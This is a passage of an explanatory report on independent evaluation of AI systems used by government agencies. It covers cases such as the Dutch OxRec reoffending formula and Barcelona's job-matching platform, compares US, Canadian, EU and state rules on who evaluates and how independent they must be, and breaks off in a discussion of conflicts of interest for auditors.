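# Independent evaluation of AI systems used by government agencies: independence, scope and liability

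## What an independent evaluation is and why AI makes it harder

An independent evaluation of a government AI system is an examination by someone outside both the public body that uses the system and the company that supplies it, ending in a report that others can rely on. Governments use AI to shortlist job seekers, award housing benefit, forecast where crime will happen and estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. Outside evaluators have examined systems of all these kinds. They found some to be sound, but in others they found faults that had persisted through years of daily use.

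In an invented example, a benefits agency receives 200,000 applications a year, about 800 every working day. It buys an assistant built on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to read and produce text. The assistant reads each applicant's file (the form, payslips, letters and old case notes) and recommends granting the application, refusing it or investigating it. A caseworker then makes the decision. If one recommendation in a hundred is wrong, there will be 2,000 wrong recommendations a year. The agency wants to know before it starts using the assistant whether the error rate is closer to one in a hundred or one in ten.

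### Who has a stake in the answer

The agency is the public body that uses the system and answers for the decisions its staff make with it. It wants to know whether the system suits its own caseload. It would also like a document to cite when a court or newspaper asks about the system.

The vendor, the company that builds or supplies the system, has an interest in selling it. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) read 39 FactSheets, forms on which vendors describe their AI products to a coalition of US state and local governments, and interviewed people from both vendors and governments. Officials hoped the forms would help them judge whether a product was good enough. Many vendors treated the forms as advertising and worried that including details would help competitors or create legal risk. Twenty-one of the 39 forms gave no performance results, and 18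 of those 21 mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a figure.

The evaluator examines the system and reports on it. Evaluators want access to the system, a fee, and a reputation that the report doesn't damage. A client who dislikes the findings can make it hard to have all three.

The people affected also have an interest in the evaluation. In the invented case they are the applicants, who want the right decision on their own file and somebody to complain to if they do not get it. They sign no contract and rarely choose what the evaluator looks at. The interests of affected people can also conflict. The Dutch probation service has used a formula named OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate whether a suspect or convicted person will reoffend, according to *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), a press release from the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, the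 Dutch justice inspectorate. An estimate that is too high may lead to that person spending months in prison, while one that is too low may put somebody else in danger.

### Five ways of checking

People use "audit", "assessment", "evaluation" and "assurance" almost interchangeably, and *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) attributes mismatched expectations to this habit. It helps to distinguish five activities, because a system can pass one and fail another badly.

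In an internal review, the agency's own staff do the checking, as the probation service did with OxRec. In 2020, Professor Gijs van Dijck published an article warning that the formula could lead to ethnic profiling. OxRec uses a person's income and neighbourhood, which can stand in for a migration background. The probation service considered the warning and concluded that there was no discrimination, but did not measure whether this was right.

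An external evaluation followed five years later. The inspectorate's staff examined the program code, its version history and the design documents, and published the results in February 2026 as *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"). They found that the software applied the formula for prisoners to people outside prison, and vice versa, and that it gave drug problems too little weight. Both errors dated from 2018, when the service began using OxRec. Using a computer simulation, the inspectors estimated that the faults they found in the software and the method put about 21% of cases in the wrong risk category for general reoffending, twice as often too low as too high. They did not examine how far probation officers and judges had followed the wrong scores, so the effect on sentences is unknown.

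An audit in the strict sense measures a system against a standard stated beforehand. When the Netherlands Court of Audit wanted to audit government algorithms, it found that the government had no set of basic requirements for them, so the court drew one up in 2021. Its *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that three of the nine met all the requirements. The office that handles identity data failed partly because it had outsourced its algorithm and could not check for itself whether the algorithm judged passport photographs correctly.

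An easier kind of audit checks whether the vendor's own claims are true. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration points out in *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024) that this lends itself to a yes or no answer, and that consumer law already punishes false claims. But an auditor has very little to check if the vendor makes no specific claims, for example if it writes "high accuracy" without giving a figure.

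Certification gives buyers a certificate they can rely on without seeing the evidence behind it. The best-known public scheme is the Common Criteria, under which many governments recognise security certificates for computer products. Kuehnert and colleagues found that US local governments also rely on private data-security certificates when they buy AI, but no comparable certificates exist for a model's behaviour, its bias or its fitness for a particular job. UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, is preparing to accredit firms that would certify AI management under the standard ISO/IEC 42001. Such a certificate covers how a company runs its AI work, so it would not show the benefits agency whether the assistant reads payslips correctly.

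Continuing monitoring means checking a system while it is in use. *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, advises agencies to decide in advance how much drift in a system's data and results is acceptable, and to record what they find. Without such monitoring, an agency can miss changes like those at Barcelona's public employment agency. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) analysed about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies there from 2017 to 2022. Over that time, the gap between men's and women's chances of reaching a shortlist shrank from 6.5 percentage points to 1.3. The agency had no routine of its own for detecting discriminatory outcomes, and a one-off check would have given a different result depending on the year.

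### How ordinary software gets its pass mark

Governments have bought software for decades and check it on delivery through acceptance testing, which begins with a written specification. NASA, for example, has its software teams agree with the customer at the outset on the criteria the finished product must meet. Testers then derive tests from each criterion.

Suppose the invented agency orders a payment program and specifies that nobody with savings above €16,000 may receive the benefit. A tester enters otherwise eligible applicants with savings of €15,999, €16,000 and €16,001. The program should pay the first two and reject the third, and nobody could reasonably dispute that. Under the UK government's *Schedule 14 (Testing Procedures)* (2023), part of its model contract for services, any departure from the requirements is a "Test Issue" with a severity level, and the buyer issues a certificate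 when the product satisfies its criteria. IEEE's *Acceptance Testing* notes that the result carries legal and commercial weight in many fields, because it establishes whether the supplier has delivered what the contract required.

This routine is still useful for AI. OxRec's developers had published the correct weight for drug problems, 0.571, but the software contained 0.512. Anyone who compared the code with the paper could have caught that in 2018. The inspectors also found faults that such tests would not reveal, because they could make the results wrong even if the software carried out the formula perfectly. The developers had fitted the formula to Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, while the Dutch service applied it to suspects and to people who had never gone to prison. In the Swedish data, a person counted as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month. The Dutch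 version also counted volunteering and looking after one's children. Eleven of the thirteen inputs had changed meaning in ways like this.

### Why the specification runs out

OxRec is so simple that *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, uses it to ask where traditional statistics ends and AI begins. The invented benefits assistant is much harder to evaluate, and there are four reasons why acceptance testing does not work for it.

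GAO contrasts older AI systems, in which programmers enter rules supplied by experts, with machine learning, in which the system infers its own rules from data. A tester can compare a written rule with the law, but a learned rule can be harder to check. With OxRec, a tester can at least print the learned rule, because it consists of one number for each possible answer. A language model has billions of such numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them how it treats a late payslip. Sometimes the vendor also keeps its method secret. In Barcelona, the company behind the search platform did not disclose its matching and ranking method to the employment agency or to Galdón-Clavell's team.

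The benefits assistant reads letters, so its inputs can vary without limit. An applicant may write that she has €18,000 in her account, of which €5,000 belongs to her sister, or may attach a photograph of a bank statement in Polish. No list of test cases covers what 200,000 households will send in, whereas the inspectors could run every possible combination of OxRec's inputs in their simulation because each input is a choice from a short list. The model may also produce different outputs for two files that a caseworker would treat as identical, since, as Bogen notes, small changes of wording can change the output of these systems a good deal.

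A third difficulty is that an AI product can change after it is evaluated. OxRec's software errors stayed in place from 2018 until the inspectors found them, so the findings of a competent check in 2019 would have remained true for years. But many vendors run a language model on their own computers and can adjust or replace it overnight without any action by the agency. Officials who spoke to Kuehnert and colleagues wanted to know whether a system would keep learning from their city's data and how it might change. In its FactSheet, one vendor disclosed only that updates came "frequently". Freezing the model solves at most half of the problem, because the applicants also change.

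The last reason is that people disagree about what the system is for, and they would still disagree if engineers removed the other difficulties. GAO describes an American model that selected patients for extra care. Its developers used health spending as a stand-in for health needs. Black patients tended to spend less than white patients with the same needs, so the model scored them as lower risk and they missed out on the extra care. A tester who compared the model's predictions with actual spending could well have passed it.

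"Fair" is no easier to define than "needy". Barcelona's figures show no significant difference between men and women overall, but for mid-salary jobs, women reached the shortlist at 0.786 times the rate of men, just under the 0.80 that American guidelines treat as a warning sign. Galdón-Clavell notes that neither EU nor Spanish law sets such a threshold. Whether the system passes therefore depends on which comparison the evaluator picks and whose threshold applies. NTIA says that what counts as problematic discrimination is a normative question, to be settled by the law and norms of each field. The benefits agency has the same problem with "investigate". If the assistant learned from past investigations, it learned to pick out people caseworkers found suspicious, who were not necessarily cheating.

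### Whether to bring in an outsider

The main argument for external evaluation is that organisations are bad at finding their own mistakes. The probation service had the OxRec code, the published formula and a public warning, but still didn't notice the errors for seven years. Often nobody checks at all. In 2024 the Dutch audit office counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested, and about half had not been properly assessed for risks, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a paper on how American law should treat government AI, considers internal audit units necessary but not sufficient and proposes adding auditors from elsewhere in government. Internal evaluation is also less credible. In the benefits agency, the managers who chose the assistant would be evaluating their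 own purchase.

One argument against independent evaluation is that it takes money and time. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that Common Criteria certification takes six months to a year on average, and that many firms have opted out because of the cost. It also reports that the quality of AI assurance sold in Britain is unclear and that the firms selling it are short of skilled staff. Delay also does harm if the system is useful. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that when the Dutch Social Insurance Bank switched off one algorithm, civil servants had more to do by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. Outside evaluators also know less about the programme, and may never learn, for example, that a certain form always arrives late in August. A weak audit can be worse than none because it gives a bad system a good reputation, a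 concern that NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) calls "audit-washing".

The objection that independent evaluation costs too much looks weak for a system used on 200,000 applications a year. Each percentage point of error means 2,000 mishandled applications, which also cost money. The objection that outside evaluators know too little about the system is stronger, and the sensible response is to have the agency's own reviewers work first and give the evaluators everything they find.

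That leaves the benefits agency with three questions. The first is who should evaluate the system. The agency could ask its own statisticians, a consultancy that the vendor recommends, a university or a state inspectorate, and the choice affects how much anyone should trust the result. The second is what to evaluate, which could be the model alone or the model together with the caseworkers who may overrule it. In Barcelona, the funding terms partly settled the scope in advance by limiting the audit to bias and fairness. The third is who pays if the evaluator misses something. If the agency wrongly refuses an applicant because of a system that the evaluator approved, the applicant may go months without money, and the agency, the vendor and the evaluator will each have a reason to argue that one of the others should pay.

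## What the law requires of agencies

Whether the benefits agency needs an evaluator, and whether it may choose its own, depends on where it is. A US federal agency can use an employee from another part of the agency. A Canadian federal department must consult a qualified expert and publish the findings. In the European Union, the vendor would normally assess its own product. None of these regimes guarantees that anyone outside both the agency and the vendor will examine the assistant.

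### The American federal rules

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees US agencies, sets their rules for using AI. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024) covered AI that affected people's rights or safety. From 1 December 2024, an agency could use such a system only if it had assessed the likely impact, tested the system in realistic conditions and evaluated it independently. The evaluator could be the agency's chief AI officer, its AI oversight board or another of its offices that already did testing, as long as the evaluator had not been directly involved in developing the system. The evaluator had to review the impact assessment and test results to make sure that the system worked as intended and that its benefits outweighed its risks. The agency then had to review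 and retest the system at least once a year.

In April 2025 OMB replaced that memo with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memo applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including deciding applications for critical federal benefits and looking for benefit fraud, so the presumption would cover the invented assistant.

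For each high-impact use, the agency writes an impact assessment that records the system's purpose, the data that went into it, how it may affect people's privacy and civil rights, and what it costs. An independent reviewer within the agency, who must not have taken part in developing the system, then reads the assessment and notes any concerns or gaps. The reviewer doesn't have to test the system. The comments must go into the file and to the official who signs to accept the risk, but the official doesn't have to follow them.

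The independence requirement is weaker than it looks for software that an agency buys. In the hypothetical example, the vendor developed the assistant, so on a literal reading almost everyone at the benefits agency is independent of it, including the manager who chose it. M-24-10 also required someone with no direct part in operating the system to oversee the yearly review. M-25-21 largely lets the agency decide when to conduct later reviews, but the agency must plan to reassess the system after significant modifications.

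The agency does have to test a high-impact system before using it. If the vendor will not hand over the code, model or data, the agency can send queries to the system and study the answers, or give test data to the vendor and get the results back. The latter method leaves the vendor running the test. (A companion memo on procurement, M-25-22, deals with the access that agencies should write into contracts.)

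Agencies can lawfully avoid these requirements in several ways. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. The agency must let people opt out where possible, and should still apply the usual practices where practicable. OMB sets no numerical limit on scale or duration. If the benefits agency tried the assistant on a tenth of its caseload for six months, the pilot would include 10,000 applicants.

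The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system. The officer must first find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system, that compliance would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify each year that it is still valid, and the agency must normally publish a summary of the waiver and its justification. However, the same officer is also responsible for promoting AI adoption in the agency.

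The memo exempts intelligence agencies from its practices for high-impact AI. It also excludes AI that is part of a national security system, whichever agency runs it.

If a high-impact use does not comply and none of these exceptions applies, the agency must safely end it. OMB gave agencies a year, until 3 April 2026, to prepare.

### What agencies did at the deadline

The rules covered a few hundred systems. The government's 2025 inventory listed about 3,600 uses of AI, 12% of them high-impact, according to *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, an article on the federal technology news site FedScoop. GovExec (2026) reported 445 high-impact uses, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The inventory leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies.

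The duty to stop using non-compliant AI had some effect. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams, and had retired four others or moved them out of deployment. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short of the requirements.

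Other agencies' compliance was less convincing. A NASA spokesperson said that the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but according to NASA's inventory, nobody had completed the independent review. The Environmental Protection Agency had one deployed high-impact use that did not yet meet all the requirements, and it had relabelled another system, for managing records, as not high-impact. The Department of Energy relabelled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot in the same way, which freed them from the requirements. Energy was also one of the few agencies with a waiver in force. Its chief AI officer had waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos, even though the department classed the tool as not high-impact.

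Five departments, including Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security, had published no update and did not reply to FedScoop. Homeland Security's immigration officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by matching their faces against a database. In January 2026, FedScoop found that the department listed the app as deployed while still working on its impact assessment.

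Homeland Security published its update in July, three months late. It had filled in most of the missing fields for its more than 50 high-impact uses. But FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that Customs and Border Protection had downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason, and had erased the safeguards it previously listed. It also reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had moved a licence-plate tool back to "pilot", although the department recorded it as operational since September 2025. Pilots are exempt, and the tool's safeguard fields, which had previously read "in-progress", were now empty.

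Each of these entries may have an innocent explanation. An agency can discover that it misclassified a system, or scale a programme back. An outsider cannot tell, because the agency supplies the label and the evidence for it, and decides whether to publish either. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, asked what had been happening between April and July with the uses that had no recorded safeguards. Under M-25-21, an agency should have switched off any non-compliant use, but the memo sets no further penalty for an agency that doesn't.

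The department then made its own rules easier to waive. A directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on particular uses such as improper large-scale surveillance, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so on paper OMB's conditions still bind the officer. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected that the waiver needs no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices and has no expiry date.

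### When the agency decides whether the rules apply

Agencies can relabel systems because OMB's definition of high-impact AI depends on the words "principal basis". Even if a system is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses, the agency can conclude that its output is not a principal basis for any decision. An official documents this in writing for the chief AI officer, and the agency publishes a summary. The 2025 inventory contained 110 uses relabelled this way. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the inventory, called the definition "extremely narrow" in FedScoop. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier rules, would rather ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, because that is much easier to determine.

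In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, tried to define the phrase. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) treats M-25-21 as still in force and explains how OPM interprets it. When a program screens résumés and recommends rejecting some applicants, OPM generally does not consider the use high-impact if an official reviews the underlying documents, reaches an independent conclusion and justifies it from the record. If officials in practice just approve the program's recommendations, the use is high-impact, regardless of the written procedures.

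OPM's chief information officer defended the memo as help for "overly cautious" agencies that had treated any use of AI in hiring as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The concern is fair, because requiring a full assessment of every search tool will waste a lot of effort and may lead staff to treat the assessments as paperwork. Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer instructions but pointed out that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates will probably strongly influence who gets the job.

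The bigger problem, I would argue on OPM's own test, is circularity.

 

Suppose the invented agency has 40 caseworkers for its 800 files a day. Each caseworker then has 20 files and, in an eight-hour day, 24 minutes for each. That may be enough time to read the payslips and letters afresh, but caseworkers may instead skim the recommendation and click "accept". The assistant could fall outside the high-impact rules only if they read the file. Finding out whether they do means watching them work, which is a large part of what an evaluation would involve, so the agency is assuming part of the evaluation's result when it decides whether it needs one.

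New York City already lets employers determine whether their automated tools are covered by its bias audit law, Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. Employers who use a covered tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must obtain an independent bias audit no more than a year before using it, and publish a summary. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if its output is the sole factor in the decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides human conclusions.

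Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tools. The 373 employers that published no audit may have broken the law, used no such tool, or decided that theirs fell outside the definition. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because these cases look the same from the outside. Federal agencies must at least write down their reasons for taking a presumed high-impact use off the list, but, as the travellers' app shows, those reasons do not always reach the public.

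### Canada's published peer review

Canada uses a broader test. The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019) covers any system, tool or statistical model that a federal institution uses to make an administrative decision or "a related assessment about a client". That definition would probably cover a system that recommends refusing somebody's benefit, even if a caseworker made the final decision.

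The department first fills in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire with weighted questions on matters such as the system's design, the type of decision and the data. The total score determines the project's impact level, from 1 (little impact) to 4 (very high impact). Levels 2 to 4 require peer review. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that levels 2 and 3 need at least one expert, while level 4 needs at least two experts and two independent reports.

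These experts can come from government, a university, a civil society organisation or a private firm. They need at least five years of relevant experience, or a mix of education and experience that the department accepts instead. The guide recommends choosing someone from outside the department but does not require it, so a department could comply by using one of its own employees, as a US agency can.

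Reviewers begin by checking the questionnaire. If the answers do not match the evidence, they should stop until the department has resolved the discrepancy, because the impact level determines which other rules apply. This is a useful check on self-classification, and the American rules have no equivalent. But it cannot catch a project wrongly scored at level 1, because projects at that level need no peer review.

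The reviewers then assess data quality, fairness, privacy, security and the model. They work mainly from the department's documents and need not reproduce its results. The guide suggests allowing one to three months. The report and the department's response go to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, and the department must publish the review before the system goes live. If security, privacy or intellectual property prevents this, it can publish a plain-language summary instead.

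Publication is the strongest part of the Canadian scheme because it lets an applicant's lawyer or a journalist read the reviewer's findings and ask why the department went ahead anyway. But the directive does not require a favourable review before launch. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government spending and administration, can respond to breaches of the directive with any measure that it considers appropriate and the Financial Administration Act allows.

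The directive does not cover systems in test environments, or the Auditor General, the Privacy Commissioner and other officers who answer to Parliament. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 after its fourth review. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger accountability for senior officials and better testing and monitoring among the changes.

### The European Union's self-assessment

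The EU's AI Act places the main duty to evaluate on the "provider", which is usually the vendor but is the agency itself when it builds a system for its own use. The Act classes many public-sector systems as high-risk, including those that decide eligibility for essential benefits, assess asylum applications or help police judge whether somebody will offend.

For most of these uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. The vendor of the benefits assistant would do this without an outside examiner. It would have to repeat the assessment if it later modified the system substantially.

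Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, are the main exception among these uses. A provider that has fully applied the EU's official technical standards can choose between assessing its own system and going to a notified body, an organisation that a member state designates to check products. Otherwise, including when no such standards exist, it must use a notified body. The Act sets rules for these bodies' independence and insurance. When the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a public regulator called the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

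Under the EU AI Act, an agency must separately carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses most kinds of high-risk system. The assessment describes how and how often the agency will use the system, who may be affected, what harm they may suffer, how staff will oversee the system and what will happen if things go wrong. The agency then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. The Act requires less independence here than M-25-21 does, because the agency does the assessment itself and no independent reviewer has to read it.

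Providers can also conclude that a listed system is not high-risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or does not materially influence the decision. This exemption resembles the American "principal basis" test, but a system that profiles individuals always remains high-risk. The benefits assistant uses personal data to judge whether an applicant deserves investigation, so its vendor would struggle to use the exemption. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A regulator can also temporarily allow the use of an unassessed system for exceptional reasons such as public security.

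If a system breaks the rules, the market surveillance authority can order the provider to correct or withdraw it. Companies can face fines, and each member state decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined. These rules will not help applicants soon, because amendments in 2026 moved the start of the duties for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The original Act also gave providers and public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply.

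### Laws on a single technology

Some legislatures have passed narrower laws that specify more precisely what evaluators should look for. Washington State requires agencies that deploy facial recognition to make their vendors provide a technical connection through which independent testers can measure the system's accuracy and compare results between groups, for example by skin tone, sex or age. If a test reveals material unfair differences, the vendor has 90 days to produce and implement a plan to reduce them. The law does not require anyone to run these tests, so a system may go untested. It also exempts some uses tied to federal requirements, including identity checks at airports and seaports.

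Police in Virginia may use a facial recognition product only if it has achieved at least 98% true positives, with minimal variation between demographic groups, in an evaluation by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory. NIST works for neither the police nor the vendor, a degree of independence that an agency could hardly get by hiring an evaluator. The threshold also makes it clear whether a product qualifies. But NIST tests the algorithm on its own collections of images, and a detective with a blurred still from a shop camera may get much worse results. The threshold also does not cover what the detective does with a match.

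The First Step Act of 2018 required the Justice Department to develop a tool for estimating federal prisoners' risk of reoffending, which affects who can earn earlier release. The Act also provided for an independent committee to advise on the tool, named PATTERN, and required the committee's host to be a nonpartisan, nonprofit organisation with expertise in such tools. The department's research arm, the National Institute of Justice, chose the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, so the department selected the host of the committee reviewing its own tool. Critics questioned whether Hudson had the expertise the Act required, and the dispute over the choice damaged confidence in the committee from the start.

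The Act also requires the department to revalidate the tool, PATTERN, every year. Researchers who did this found errors in how the earlier version scored prisoners, and the department issued a corrected one. They also found that PATTERN overpredicted reoffending for some groups, including Black women compared with white women. An expert committee had advised on the tool before its release, but these faults emerged only when researchers later checked the tool against data.

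### Duties on AI developers

Other rules apply to the companies that build the most capable AI models. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The White House accord of September 2026 also concerns developers. Neither provides a check on an agency's own use of AI. An auditor could approve all of a developer's safety measures without seeing a benefits application, and an agency's assistant built on that developer's model could still misread Polish bank statements.

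### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who evaluates | Independence required | When | If the system fails | Main exceptions or limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, M-24-10 (rescinded) | Chief AI officer, oversight board or testing office | No direct part in development | Before use, then yearly | Stop using it | Waivers, one-year extensions, intelligence agencies |
| US, M-25-21 | Reviewer within the agency | No part in development | Before an official accepts the risk | Stop using it | Pilots, waivers, intelligence agencies, uses judged not high-impact |
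| Canada, Directive | One or more qualified experts | Disclosure and handling of conflicts; outsider recommended | Before launch, with publication | Treasury Board chooses the measure | Level 1 projects, test environments, officers of Parliament |
| EU, most public-sector uses | Provider | None | Before sale or use, and after substantial modification; from December 2027 | Correction, withdrawal or fines | Uses judged not high-risk, national security |
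| EU, biometrics | Provider, notified body or market surveillance authority | Statutory rules for notified bodies | As above | As above | Self-assessment if the provider fully applies official standards |
| EU, fundamental rights assessment | Agency | None | Before first use; from December 2027 | Depends on the regulator and national rules | Critical infrastructure |
| Washington State, facial recognition | Any legitimate independent tester | Independent tests | No fixed date | Vendor must reduce unfair differences | Nobody has to run a test; some federally linked uses |
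| Virginia, police facial recognition | NIST | Federal laboratory | Before approval | Police may not use the product | Does not test local images or police practice |
| First Step Act, PATTERN | Review committee, then yearly revalidation | Nonpartisan host with expertise | During development, then yearly | Justice Department revises the tool | Committee only advises |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Independent auditor | No involvement in using or developing the tool | Within the year before use | Civil penalties | Employer judges whether its tool is covered |

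## Conflicts of interest that disqualify an evaluator

M-25-21, the current US memo, disqualifies a reviewer only for having taken part in developing the system. A reviewer who checks the system with a tool that the vendor built still qualifies. Accountants, government auditors, software testers and procurement officers have longer lists of forbidden ties, several of which were written after serious failures. Most of these rules suit AI with small changes, but they barely cover an evaluator whose own software shares the faults of the system it is checking.

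### Auditors of company accounts

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships that it left out of its accounts. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. An auditor in that position stands to lose a lot of money if it upsets the client, and may be checking its own colleagues' work.

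Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act bars a listed company's auditor from selling it bookkeeping, valuations, actuarial work, internal auditing, legal services or the design of financial information systems, among other things. Tax advice and most other services remain legal if the company's audit committee approves them in advance. The partner who leads the audit and the partner who reviews it must each hand over to someone else after five years. A firm also may not audit a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year.

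The ban on selling other services can easily be extended to AI evaluators, since an evaluator that labelled the vendor's training data or tuned its model would be checking its own work. The statistical evidence for the ban is weaker than the Enron case suggests. The legal scholar Roberta Romano reviewed the research in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005) and found that most studies showed no link between an auditor's other fees and worse audits. The ban may still be worth having because outsiders trust an auditor more if it sells nothing else to the client.

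Rotation suits AI evaluation less well than financial auditing. A company's books change little from year to year, but a vendor may replace its model several times in five years, and an evaluator who remembers last year's faults knows where to look. Cooling-off periods matter more, because AI companies and their evaluators recruit from the same small pool of people. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, recommends such periods for moves in both directions. The waiting period in Sarbanes-Oxley covers only people who leave the auditor for the client. The opposite move is at least as worrying for the benefits agency, because an engineer could join the evaluator and be asked to find faults in the assistant they built.

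### Auditors of government

GAO first published its *Government Auditing Standards*, known as the Yellow Book, in 1972, when the federal government was sending growing sums to states and cities and wanted their spending audited consistently. GAO tightened the rules on independence in January 2002, weeks after Enron's bankruptcy. The current version lists seven threats to an auditor's independence. The examples below apply them to the fictional benefits agency.

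| Threat | What it means | Example at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The auditor stands to gain or lose from the result | The evaluator hopes to win a larger contract from the vendor |
| Self-review | The auditor judges its own earlier work | The evaluator wrote the test cases that the vendor used to tune the assistant |
| Bias | The auditor's convictions colour its judgement | The lead evaluator has campaigned against any use of AI in welfare |
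| Familiarity | The auditor is too close to the people involved | The lead evaluator is married to the project manager |
| Undue influence | Somebody puts pressure on the auditor | The agency withholds payment until the evaluator softens a finding |
| Management participation | The auditor takes decisions that belong to management | The evaluator decides how many applicants the assistant should send for investigation |
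| Structural | The auditor's place in the organisation limits its freedom | An in-house reviewer reports to the official who bought the assistant |

An auditor who finds a threat to independence has to judge how serious it is and look for a safeguard that reduces it to an acceptable level, such as taking the conflicted person off the team or asking another organisation to repeat part of the work. If no safeguard is enough, the auditor must decline the job or stop work on it. The Yellow Book disqualifies an auditor outright for a few ties. An outside auditor loses its independence if it designs an IT system that plays a significant role in running the area under audit, or makes more than insignificant changes to the system's source code.

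I would borrow this approach first because it can deal with ties that nobody thought to list. The source-code rule needs widening, since somebody can change how a language model treats applicants by rewriting its standing instructions or choosing different training examples, without touching any code. The weakness of the approach is that auditors assess the threats to their own independence, and an auditor who hopes to win the vendor's next contract may sincerely believe that this doesn't affect their judgment.

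### Testers of software

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking systems and software, divides independence into three parts. Technical independence means the checkers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem. Managerial independence means the checkers choose what to test and how, and can report without the developers' approval. Financial independence means someone outside the development organisation controls the checkers' budget, so that the organisation cannot spend it on something else if the project runs short of money.

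No single disaster produced the standard, but NASA's best-known use of the idea followed one. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, the presidential commission on the accident and the National Research Council recommended stronger independent checking, and NASA opened a separate facility for checking software in 1993. (A failed seal had destroyed *Challenger*, not a software fault.)

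The US government also uses independent verification for welfare computing. In 1997 California abandoned a statewide child-support system after spending about $100 million. Under a federal regulation, 45 CFR 95.626, the Department of Health and Human Services can now require independent verification of state IT projects that it helps to fund. The grounds include missing a legal deadline or a critical milestone, and being at risk of failure or a major cost overrun. The verifier must be independent of the state unless the department grants an exception.

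That regulation would be a poor model for the benefits assistant because its triggers are mostly signs of a project in trouble, such as lateness and overspending. An AI system can be delivered on time and within budget and still misread payslips. IEEE's three parts suit the assistant much better. Technical independence also covers tools, so the checkers should use their own where they can and test any they share with the developers, in case an error in the tool hides an error in the product. Engineers wrote this with tools such as simulators in mind, but it applies even more strongly to AI.

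### Firms that work on both sides of a contract

Procurement law addresses the conflicts of interest that arise when a company has several roles at once. Haynes Boone's *Preventing the Fox from Guarding the Henhouse* traces a 2022 reform to McKinsey, a consultancy that advised both drug companies and their regulator. American lawyers sort such conflicts into three kinds. A company has unequal access to information if one government contract gives it private knowledge that helps it win another. It benefits from biased ground rules if it helped write the requirements for a contract it then bids for. It has impaired objectivity if its other interests could distort its advice, as when it evaluates its own product.

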